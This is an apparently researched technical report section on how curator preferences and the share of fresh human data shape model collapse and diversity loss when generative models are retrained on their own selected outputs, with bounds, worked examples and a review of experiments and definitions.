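In the last column, cutting the fresh share f from 90% to 50% raises the preferred type's share by 14 points, and cutting it from 50% to 10% raises it by another 57. The second cut has a larger effect because large-K picking can at most double the preferred type's share, and the picked data then makes up only a fraction 1 − f of the mix. While the preferred type is rare, it grows without help from the fresh data only if 2 × (1 − f) is above 1, which requires a fresh share below 50%. Its growth stops once preferred outputs mostly compete with each other.

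For large K and a fixed taste, Wei and colleagues give the equilibrium in closed form:

p(x) = f × p_fresh(x) × Z / (Z − (1 − f) × w(x)).

Here w(x) is the picking weight of x, and Z is the average weight of the model's outputs at equilibrium. The formula follows from setting pₜ₊₁ equal to pₜ in the update and solving for pₜ. Z is the one value above (1 − f) × (highest weight) that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the two-type example with f = 50%, Z is 1.25, so the preferred type's share is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1.25/(1.25 − 1) = 25%.

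An output whose weight equals the average Z keeps the same share it has in the fresh data. Outputs with higher weights gain share and those with lower weights lose it, but an output that curators never pick still keeps a fraction f of its share of the fresh data.

So curators still influence a loop with fresh data. Theorem 2.3 of Ferbach and colleagues puts a minimum on that influence for any K. If the first model matches the fresh data and the reward has an upper limit, then after every round

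(average of w) ≥ (average of w in the fresh data) + f²(1 − f) × [(K − 1)/K] × (variance of w in the fresh data) / w_max.

For the two-type example with f = 50% and large K, this guarantees a preferred share of only 10.6%, while the actual final share is 25%. A long-run version of the theorem replaces f²(1 − f) with f(1 − f) and guarantees 11.1% (own arithmetic).

Both guarantees shrink to zero as the fresh share approaches zero, even though picking has the most effect there. This happens because the proof counts only the variation from the fresh data and understates even that. The variance of a mixture is at least f times the variance of its fresh part, but the proof uses f². With the better bound, the long-run factor becomes 1 − f, which grows as the fresh share falls and guarantees 12.3% in the example (own derivation).

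### A floor under rare content

The update formula also gives a very simple protection for rare content. The curated part of the mix can't be negative, so from the first retraining onward

pₜ(x) ≥ f × p_fresh(x).

If fresh human data makes up a fraction f of the training mix, each output's share of what the model produces stays at or above f times its share of the fresh data (own derivation). For example, if f is 10%, a subject that makes up 1% of human writing keeps at least 0.1% of the output. This holds for any choice set size and any reward, including one that drifts, and when part of the mix comes from other models.

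The floor implies that an output keeps a share of at least m if the fresh share f is at least m divided by the output's share of the fresh data. If each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the fresh data, 80% fresh data is enough to keep each class at 8% or more, and 10% is enough to keep each at 1% or more.

With finite data, the floor holds only on average, because one round's fresh examples can miss a rare subject by chance. The floor also depends on humans having written the fresh data. If half the training data is labeled fresh, but people used a chatbot to draft a fifth of that half, the true fresh share is 40% and the floor is lower too.

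### Choosing which fresh data to add

The floor depends only on the product of f and p_fresh, so a developer can protect a particular kind of output by raising either the amount of fresh data or that kind's share of it. Wei and colleagues turn this into a method for choosing the cheapest fresh data that meets a set of minimum shares.

Their method tries many values of the curated share. For each, it solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the cheapest fresh data that guarantee the minimums. It then keeps the cheapest solution overall. Their theorem covers only very small curated shares because its proof needs a single equilibrium. When the outputs to protect share no features with the others, the guarantee reduces to the floor and holds in every round at any curated share (own derivation). This helps explain why the method works far outside the theorem's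 range.

The test used CIFAR-10, with curators who started out preferring aeroplanes. The target was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output. Fresh images of these four classes cost 25 to 30 units each, compared with 1 unit for aeroplanes and automobiles and 11 to 16 for the other classes. Each round used 5,000 training images. The table shows the results after 20 rounds, with one run per setting.

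| Fresh data | Fresh share | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| All classes equally | 80% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Chosen by the method | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

A fresh share of 33% met the target when the method chose the images. When the images were spread evenly, a 50% share missed the target for all four classes, while an 80% share met it. The chosen data cost slightly more than the 50% even mix and a third less than the 80% even mix. An even mix between 50% and 80% might also have met the target, at a cost between those two, but the comparison doesn't include one.

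Nearly all the money goes on the protected classes. Guaranteeing 8% for each of four classes takes 1,600 fresh images per round, whatever the fresh share, and these cost 44,000 units (own arithmetic). The rest of the fresh data is cheap, so lowering the fresh share from 80% to 33% under the method reduces the total cost only from 46,378 to 44,043 units. The fresh share also can't go below the sum of the guaranteed minimums, which is 32% here.

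This solution protects four classes at the expense of others. About 97% of the chosen fresh images show frogs, horses, ships or trucks, and the rest show automobiles. Birds, cats, deer and dogs get no fresh images, so they have no guaranteed minimum share. If the preference for aeroplanes persisted, the exact formula predicts that these last four classes would eventually disappear (own derivation). A developer using this method has to list everything worth keeping in advance, which is difficult when the losses are in traits nobody is monitoring.

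In a second test, the minimums were 5% for frogs, 8% for horses, 10% for ships and 15% for trucks. The chosen data met all four with a fresh share of 39%. The even mix missed the minimums for ships and trucks even with 80% fresh data. Adding more of the same fresh data could not have guaranteed the 15% for trucks, because trucks make up only 10% of an even mix.

### Staying close to the fresh data

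A floor doesn't limit how much of the remaining output goes to the curators' favourites. For that, Ferbach and colleagues offer Theorem 2.4, which bounds the KL divergence between the model and the fresh data. Here the divergence is the average of ln(pₜ(x)/p_fresh(x)) over the model's own outputs. If the first model matches the fresh data and the curated share is below 1/K, then in every round

KL divergence ≤ ln( f / (1 − K(1 − f)) ).

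For K = 4, the bound is 0.41 nats when the curated share is 10% and 1.39 nats when it is 20%. The theorem gives no bound when the share is 25% or more. For K = 2, that threshold is 50% (own arithmetic).

The proof limits how common each output can become relative to the fresh data. Picking can multiply an output's share by at most K. So if no output currently exceeds C times its share of the fresh data, none will exceed f + (1 − f) × K × C times that share in the next round. This limit stays at C when C = f/(1 − K(1 − f)), and the logarithm of that value is the bound. For K = 4 and 10% curated data, C is 1.5, so no output can ever become more than 1.5 times as common as it is in the fresh data.

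An example with rare outputs shows that this threshold is not just a by-product of the proof. Suppose one fresh output in a million is of a kind that curators always pick when they see it, and that K is 4. With 90% fresh data, the share of such outputs settles at 1.5 in a million, exactly at the ceiling. With 50% fresh data, while these outputs are rare, picking quadruples their share and mixing halves the result, so the share doubles every round. After about twenty rounds, it is close to its final value of 46%, and the divergence is approaching 5.6 nats (own arithmetic).

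A loop needs less fresh data when preferences are milder. In the two-type example with large K, picking multiplies a type's share by at most 2/1.1, or 1.82, because the average weight never falls below 1.1, its value in the fresh data. Replacing K with 1.82 in the argument gives a bound whenever the curated share is below 55% (own derivation).

The required share also depends on the measure of closeness. Total variation distance is the share of a model's output that would have to change for it to match another distribution. Since a fraction f of every training mix is fresh, this distance never exceeds 1 − f, whatever K is. With 50% fresh data, the rare favourite changes 46% of the output, just under the 50% limit. The KL divergence is so large because it also depends on how unlikely the favourite was in the fresh data.

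With continuous outputs, the concentration on a favourite can be even more extreme. *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation* (2012) analyses a population genetics model that has the same form as the large-K loop. In each generation, selection favours fitter genes, while mutation replaces some genes with new ones whose fitness doesn't depend on earlier generations. Mutants correspond to fresh data, and fitness corresponds to the picking weight. When selection outweighs mutation, a positive share of the population gathers at the highest possible fitness, an effect called condensation.

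The Gaussian example of picking behaves the same way. Suppose each output has d independent traits, curators like the average value of each trait best, and their tolerance for each trait equals its variance in the fresh data. For large K, part of the output gathers at a single point whenever f is below 1/ζ(d/2), where ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … (own derivation). This never happens with one or two traits, but the threshold is 38% with three traits and 96% with ten.

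The threshold rises because hardly any fresh output is close to the ideal in all ten traits, so fresh outputs are rarely chosen over those that selection has already refined. At f = 50% and ten traits, 48% of the output gathers at the ideal, and the KL divergence grows without limit as this cluster narrows, which makes the loop unstable by that measure. The other 52% stays about as varied as the fresh data, so the loop is safe if judged by how much variety remains.

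Ferbach and colleagues also tested a mixed loop on images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 run that used the classifier's confidence as the reward, but each training set was now one third curated images and two thirds real photographs. The ten classes kept roughly equal shares, whereas the shares had become unequal without real photographs. The average reward rose and then levelled off, and precision increased. The FID score varied much less than in the earlier run.

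This matches the theory fairly well. With f = 67%, the floor keeps each class above 6.7%, and if K was 2, the ceiling keeps each below 20% (own arithmetic). The paper doesn't give K for these runs, and if it was 3 or more, Theorem 2.4 doesn't apply. The run also used the same photographs throughout, so it doesn't test the effect of adding new human data.

In the simpler simulations with points in a plane, half of the data came from the original distribution and curators chose between two candidates. These settings are exactly at the limit where the theorem stops applying, but the model still kept the rest of the distribution while generating more points in the favoured region.

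### One equilibrium from any start

Theorem 2.4 bounds the model's distance from the fresh data but doesn't show that the model settles. Zhao and colleagues prove that it does for any finite K if the fresh share is above 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for K = 2 and 75% for K = 4. The loop then has exactly one equilibrium and approaches it at a steady rate from any starting model. Their result holds even with noisy curators, as long as the noise has the same distribution for every output.

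The threshold can be derived by comparing two models that differ on a fraction d of their outputs (own derivation). Sets of K outputs from the two models then differ at most a fraction K × d of the time, and so do the outputs picked from them. If the same fresh data makes up a fraction f of each model's next training set, the next two models differ on at most K × (1 − f) × d of their outputs. The difference therefore shrinks every round if K × (1 − f) is below 1. With K = 4 and 90% fresh data, it falls to at most 40% of its previous size each round, so at most about 1% remains after five rounds.

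This argument applies whatever the curators prefer, so the amount of fresh data it requires must cover the worst-case preferences. With a single fixed reward, less fresh data may be enough. In the two-type example, there is one equilibrium at every positive share of fresh data, because the preferred type's advantage keeps falling as it becomes more common (own derivation).

Zhao and colleagues show that, under further assumptions about the reward and the fresh data, the large-K loop converges to an explicit limit without any threshold like 1 − 1/K, which would require almost entirely fresh data when K is very large. Multiplying both sides of the large-K update by the model's average weight shows that the update is a linear map of pₜ followed by rescaling. Repeating such a map leads to the same distribution from every start if there are finitely many kinds of output and all of them occur in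 the fresh data.

Fresh data also make the outcome less sensitive to small differences in reward. If two types start at 50% each and differ in reward by 0.01, the favoured type ends at 100% without fresh data. With 10% fresh data split equally between them, it settles at about 52% (own arithmetic). Zhao and colleagues prove this kind of robustness in general, but when K is finite their proof again requires a fresh share above 1 − 1/K.

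When curators' tastes drift toward what the model shows them, as in the lock-in examples, a single equilibrium is harder to secure. Wei and colleagues prove that there is one, and that the loop reaches it from any start, if

(1 − f) × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, with L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ).

Again, τ sets how strongly taste affects picks. L_p limits how much a change in the model can affect the next round, and L_w limits the effect of a change in taste. The condition permits a curated share of only about 0.3% at τ = 1 and about one part in ten billion at τ = 5. Even if taste never changes, the corresponding condition allows only 0.7% at τ = 1 (own arithmetic), while the argument for K = 2 allows 50%.

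The condition is sufficient for stability, but their own simulation shows that a loop can behave well without meeting it. With τ = 5 and a curated share of 10%, an image generator kept all ten CIFAR-10 classes close to equal shares for 20 rounds, whether curators started out preferring aeroplanes or cats.

The simulation is weaker evidence that there is only one equilibrium. With 90% fresh data, any two runs share at least 90% of their expected training mix, so they would look similar even if they were approaching different equilibria. Taste also changed very slowly in these runs. If it had stayed fixed, the closed form predicts that aeroplanes would have settled at about 19% of the output in one run, and cats at about 19% in the other (own arithmetic).

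The effect of taste was easier to see at a curated share of 50%. Aeroplanes levelled off at about 50% of the output, close to the 55% that the closed form gives for a fixed taste (own arithmetic). At a curated share of 80%, fresh data only slightly reduced the concentration on aeroplanes.

The requirement under drifting taste lies between these extremes, and one simple case has an exact answer. Suppose there are two kinds of output with no features in common, each makes up half of the fresh data, and K is large. There is a single equilibrium exactly when f is at least τ/(2 + τ), which is 33% for τ = 1 and 71% for τ = 5 (own derivation). How fast taste drifts doesn't affect this threshold. With τ = 5 and 50% fresh data, neither kind disappears, but lock-in still occurs. One kind settles at 73% and the other at 27%, with the starting conditions determining which kind dominates.

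### The thresholds side by side

All the thresholds in this table except the last are sufficient conditions, so a loop with less fresh data may still be stable. In the second row, c is Lε/α.

| What "stable" means | Setting | Fresh share that is enough | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model returns to the best available one | No curation, first model already close | Above 67%, or more if the best model fits poorly | Bertrand and colleagues |
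| The model returns to the best available one | No curation, first model already close, c below 1 | Above 2c/(1 + 2c) | Ferbach and colleagues |
| An output keeps a share of at least m | Any curation | m divided by the output's share of the fresh data | Own derivation |
| KL divergence from the fresh data stays bounded | Picking from K outputs, first model matches the fresh data | Above 1 − 1/K | Ferbach and colleagues |
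| One equilibrium from any start | Picking from K outputs, fixed tastes | Above 1 − 1/K | Zhao and colleagues |
| One equilibrium from any start | Very large K, fixed tastes, further assumptions | Any positive share | Zhao and colleagues |
| One equilibrium from any start | Drifting taste, τ = 1 | Above 99.7% | Wei and colleagues |
| One equilibrium | Drifting taste, very large K, two unrelated kinds equally common in the fresh data | τ/(2 + τ) or more | Own derivation |

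## Do real training pipelines behave like the modelled loop?

Most of the theory so far describes a loop in which each model learns only from the latest round's data and fits it perfectly. But developers usually keep old data, train on answers to many different prompts, penalise drift, and complete only a few rounds. They also often start each new model from a broad base model.

Most of these practices weaken the pull toward curators' favourites, but only some change the loop's end state. The table shows the effect of each one separately in the two-type example, with large K and no fresh data. Curators prefer one type to the other by two to one, and the preferred type starts at 10% of the output. All figures are this report's own calculations.

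| Change to the loop | Preferred share after ten rounds | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Developers keep all old data, in equal batches | 35% | 100% |
| Only one training output in ten had to compete with others | 21% | 100% |
| Each new model starts from the same base model and moves halfway toward its training data | 25% | 25% |
| Developers use RLHF with a KL penalty of 1, measured from the same base model | 18% | 18% |

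Stopping early also helps. After three rounds, the unmodified loop has reached 47%.

### Keeping old data

Under replacement, each model trains only on the newest data, while under accumulation it also trains on the data from all earlier rounds. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that accumulation is closer to how the web grows and that it removes the worst effects of training on model outputs.

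In their main experiment, they trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size, which was used to train a fresh model. When the new dataset replaced the earlier data, the error on unseen stories rose from round to round for every model. When it was added to the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell.

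Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could explain the difference. To check this, the researchers ran a version that discarded the old stories but generated enough new ones to match the size of the accumulated dataset. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered in itself. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those "original" stories, so the experiment compares older and newer synthetic text rather than human and synthetic text.)

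A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules gave similar results over eight rounds. The results were less reassuring for variational autoencoders, an older kind of image generator, trained on photographs of celebrities. With replacement, the generated faces eventually became nearly identical. Accumulation made the error rise much more slowly but didn't stop it. The faces still varied in major traits such as gender but no longer showed details such as glasses.

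Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with the same kind of linear regression that Zhu and colleagues used to study edited text. With d inputs, T data points per round and noise of variance σ², the test error under accumulation after n rounds is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, whereas under replacement the formula has n instead of the sum. In the earlier example with 1,000 data points and 100 inputs, the error after ten rounds is 0.17σ² with accumulation, compared with 1.11σ² with replacement (own arithmetic).

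The terms shrink this fast because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise moves the model only 1/i as far as it would under replacement, and the error depends on the square of that movement. If developers discard old data but generate ever larger synthetic datasets, the terms shrink only as 1/i, and the error grows logarithmically without limit.

### How much weight old data should get

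Even when the error stays bounded, using synthetic data can be worse than not using it. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin and colleagues study a simpler problem, estimating the mean of a distribution from all the data so far. If only the first batch is human and all batches are weighted equally, the variance of the estimate rises to π²/6 times that of an estimate from the first batch alone, so ignoring the later batches would be more accurate. The paper credits this constant to Dey and Donoho (2024).

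New human data changes this. Amin and colleagues calculate the variance exactly for any mix of human and synthetic data. If the share f of fresh human data in each new batch is above one half, the variance falls in proportion to 1/t over t rounds, as it would with purely human data. If f is below one half, the variance falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/t^(2f). With 10% fresh data, the total number of rounds must increase 32-fold to halve the variance (own arithmetic).

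They also prove that when the synthetic share is high enough, giving the first batch extra weight beats equal weighting. The best weights depend on how the data arrive. If each round combines a fresh batch with an equally large synthetic one and discards everything older, the best weight for the fresh batch is 0.618. This is one divided by the golden ratio, so the rule is called golden ratio weighting. In the long run, its variance is 62% of that from using the fresh batch alone, compared with 67% for equal weights (own derivation). The synthetic batch helps because it carries information from earlier fresh data that the developer has discarded.

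Golden ratio weighting requires a developer to know which examples are synthetic, but keeping all the data doesn't. Giving extra weight to the oldest data requires only dates, so it is more practical than golden ratio weighting for text from the web.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a third arrangement, from 2024 work by Kazdan and colleagues. Data accumulate, but each model trains on a sample of limited size from the pool. In experiments, the test error appears to level off, although Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof that it must.

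### Accumulation when people pick

All of these results concern uncurated outputs, where the main danger is random error. Human selection is different because it pushes the model in the same direction every round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues name human filtering as a subject for future work.

Suppose a developer keeps the original data and adds an equally large batch of picked outputs every round. If s is the model's current share of the preferred type, large-K picking gives a batch with a share of 2s/(1 + s). After t rounds the pool holds t + 1 batches, so the next one makes up 1/(t + 2) of the new pool, and

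next share = s + [1/(t + 2)] × s(1 − s)/(1 + s).

The next table gives the resulting shares for replacement and accumulation (own arithmetic).

| Round | K = 2, replaced | K = 2, accumulated | Large K, replaced | Large K, accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 12% | 18% | 14% |
| 3 | 21% | 14% | 47% | 21% |
| 5 | 34% | 15% | 78% | 26% |
| 10 | 73% | 18% | 99% | 35% |

Accumulation makes a large difference over a few rounds. With large K, the preferred type passes 50% in the fourth round under replacement but only in the 27th under accumulation, where it then takes about 1,250 rounds to reach 90% (own arithmetic).

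When data accumulates, the share of preferred outputs still tends to 100%. The step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... have an infinite sum, so repeated selection can keep moving the share toward that limit. In the regression example, the noise contributions 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... have a finite sum. Accumulation can therefore limit random error without limiting the effect of a consistent preference.

Adding new human data to every batch does limit that effect. In this example, the long-run share is then the same as under replacement with the same fraction f of fresh human data. It is 25% for f = 50% and 82% for f = 10% (own derivation). Accumulation only makes the share approach that level more slowly. If nobody adds human data after the start, the original batch shrinks to 9% of the pool after ten rounds and 1% after 99.

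Unpopular outputs also last much longer when data accumulates than when each batch replaces the last. After t rounds, every output keeps at least 1/(t + 1) of its original share, because the first batch is still in the pool. If curators pick one kind of picture a tenth as often as its share of the output would suggest, after ten rounds it keeps about 12% of its original share under accumulation and one ten-billionth under replacement (own arithmetic).

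These figures assume that each round adds the same amount of data, but real training sets have grown much faster than that. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its Llama 1, 2 and 3 models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. If Llama 3's data had included all of Llama 2's, 87% of it would have been new (own arithmetic). In the two-type example, if each picked batch is as large as the whole existing pool, the preferred share reaches 79% after ten rounds instead of 35% (own arithmetic). Keeping old data therefore protects variety only while they make up a substantial part of the mix.

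The main theorem in *Escaping Collapse* covers the case where data accumulates and is curated. But it assumes that curation is an error-free test of correctness, so it doesn't show what happens to variety when people select outputs by taste.

### Starting points, penalties and prompts

Much of the theory treats each model as the direct successor of the last. Bertrand and colleagues' stability theorem also assumes that each model starts training from its predecessor's parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues point this out and say that, to their knowledge, no developer has trained a frontier model this way. Their examples include GPT-4, the first three generations of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.

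The model that each round starts from matters whenever training is too short to fit the data fully. Suppose training moves a model only halfway from its starting distribution toward that of the training data. If each round starts from the previous round's model, the preferred type in the two-type example reaches 79% after ten rounds and continues toward 100%. If each round starts from the same base model, the share settles at 25%, because restarting has the same effect as using 50% fresh data (own derivation). In Wang and colleagues' news experiments, the rightward shift was also smaller when each round restarted from the base model.

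This protection depends on the base model staying the same. When a developer trains a new base model on web data that includes earlier curated outputs, the starting point changes too.

A KL penalty works similarly. If developers always measure drift from the original model, RLHF with a fixed reward has the same target however often they repeat it. With a penalty of 1, the preferred type's share stays at 18%. If they measure drift from the latest model instead, each round doubles the odds again, and the share reaches 99% after ten rounds (own arithmetic). Readers can therefore infer little about long-run drift from a reported KL penalty unless they also know which model drift is measured from.

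Prompts do more to preserve a model's range of topics than its range of styles. Each new prompt brings in something a person wrote, so a chatbot that gets questions about tax law will keep discussing tax law even if curators prefer sport. But a preference for cheerful answers to one set of questions may spread to answers that nobody compared.

Many outputs also enter the training data without being chosen over an alternative. If only one in ten is chosen this way and the rest are random samples from the current model, the preferred share after ten rounds is 21% instead of 99% (own arithmetic). Like accumulation, this slows the loop without changing its end point.

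### Language models trained repeatedly on selected outputs

The experiments that come closest to a real pipeline train a language model for several rounds on outputs that a program has selected. The table lists four, newest first.

| Experiment | Model | Rounds | What the program selected for | What the researchers tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 10 | One news topic | Shares of four topics |
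| Falahati and colleagues (2026) | Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 30 | Helpfulness, safety or both | Both rewards and the share of distinct word pairs |
| Yi and colleagues (2025) | SmolLM2, 135 million | 15 | Similarity to human summaries | Summary scores |
| Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5 | Correct answers | Problems solved in one or several tries |

In each round of the GPT-2 experiment, the model wrote 5,000 news texts, and a simulated curator selected 2,500 for further training. When the curator initially favoured sport, that topic came to dominate the texts, and an initial preference for science and technology had a similar effect. The experiment measured narrowing only by topic shares, so it can't show whether the sports articles themselves became more alike.

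The same experiment shows a gap between theory and actual training. Wei and colleagues wanted world news to make up at least 15% of the output. With 90% fresh data split evenly among the four topics, a perfectly fitted model would produce at least 22.5% world news (own calculation), but GPT-2 produced 12%. With 50% fresh data, the result was about the same.

The researchers knew that GPT-2 fell short of the theory, so they raised the share of world news in the fresh data to about 44% (calculated from the reported costs). If the model fit its training data perfectly, world news would then make up at least about 40% of the output. It made up 14% of GPT-2's output, still below the target. In this case, imperfect training mattered more than the curator's taste, and a developer who relied on the theoretical minimum would have badly overestimated how well fresh data protected world news.

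The other experiments suggest that the conclusion depends strongly on how diversity is measured. Falahati and colleagues' count of distinct word pairs could detect narrower wording under a single reward, but Gemma's 32-try score on Python tasks can't detect the loss of alternative solutions.

All four models are much smaller than commercial chatbots, and none of the selection came from people choosing what they liked. Larger models might fit minority content better and so behave more as the theory predicts. They would keep more of the rare material in fresh data, but they would also learn the curators' preferences more exactly.

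Some evidence on language models comes from outside curated loops. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, cite earlier work in which self-improvement reversed during post-training, the stage after initial broad training. They also fine-tuned a model on a corpus contaminated with synthetic text in a small test and found no loss of accuracy. But no model in that test had trained on another's output over several rounds, so the result is weak evidence about loops.

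### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that much of the alarm about training on model outputs comes from vague definitions and unrealistic experiments. They read 28 papers and found eight meanings of "model collapse". Three describe average error that rises by any amount, rises catastrophically or grows without limit. Four describe outputs that lose variance, lose rare content, lose whole categories or start to include things absent from the original data. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

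Researchers who define collapse differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' image experiments, which kept the original photographs and a growing pool of synthetic images, the FID score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this a collapse because the model had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same result as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

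Definitions can also shift within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues describe early collapse as the loss of rare content, but their Gaussian theorem shows that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues trace that growth to the wandering mean, not to the lost tails. (Their formula has the variance part of the distance going to zero, when it actually approaches a positive constant, but their conclusion still holds.)

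*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also says that the field has no general definition of collapse. Xie and Hu still write that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. The first claim may hold for the simplest uncurated loops, but it doesn't describe what happens when developers keep or add human data.

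Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that studies of future models should use realistic conditions, in which datasets grow, data quality improves, computing power increases, and synthetic data accumulate alongside real data while the real share falls. Under these conditions, they don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit. They do expect models to lose some rare content and some categories, though they can't say how much or how fast.

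They also argue that total collapse would take far too long to matter. For the loop without curation where each model is a table of frequencies, they estimate that the expected number of rounds before only one output remains is proportional to the number of samples, D, times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, that means trillions of successive models.

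The formula overstates how much the variety of the original data matters. Each sample in this loop copies one from the round before, so its ancestry can be traced back through the rounds. By a standard result in population genetics, all D samples share a single ancestor after about 2D rounds on average. Total collapse therefore takes at most about that long, however varied the original data are (own derivation). With D in the trillions or more, the practical conclusion is the same.

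### How strong the realism argument is

A low average error can hide the losses people care about. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that a developer usually trains one sequence of models and can't average over many. It therefore defines collapse by the probability that a single run ends up far from the truth, and it reports a case in which diversity vanishes with probability one.

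A loop in which people select the outputs has a similar problem. If a chatbot writes excellent answers in a single style, measuring their average quality may not reveal the lack of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues note that research on accumulating data had covered only average error, so its effect on other kinds of collapse remained an open question.

Another reply is that even a little synthetic data can remove the benefit of collecting more data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result known as strong model collapse, in which a synthetic share as low as 0.1% can stop a model from improving. The harm may be smaller than this suggests. Suppose someone estimates a mean from data of which 0.1% is synthetic, and the synthetic values are off by one standard deviation on average. They shift the estimate by only a thousandth of a standard deviation, which exceeds the sampling error beyond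 about a million examples (own arithmetic). Adding more data of the same kind then helps very little, but the estimate is already excellent. The lost improvement could still matter a lot to a company that spends heavily on each small gain.

Shabgahi and colleagues designed an experiment around Schaeffer and colleagues' conditions, training Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models in six stages. Each stage added new human text, but the human share of the data fell from 100% to about a sixth. The models still degraded under ordinary training, though the researchers couldn't reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages. They report that models tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data when training ignored tokens the model already predicted with high confidence.

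The experiment is useful evidence that growing datasets and fresh text don't guarantee safety. But at every stage, the latest model rewrote all the older data, including text that people had written. Most old web pages stay as they are, so the experiment was harsher than a loop that adds new data and leaves the old data unchanged. It also didn't include selection by taste.

Schaeffer and colleagues limit their case to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, and accept that a critic could object to this. The objection is strong for curated loops, because RLHF and similar methods use people's choices after pretraining, on much smaller datasets, and a developer can repeat them far more often than a full pretraining run. The paper's estimate of the time to collapse doesn't apply to these loops either, because it concerns random sampling error. That error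 shrinks as datasets grow, but the effect of a consistent preference is as strong with a trillion examples per round as with a million.
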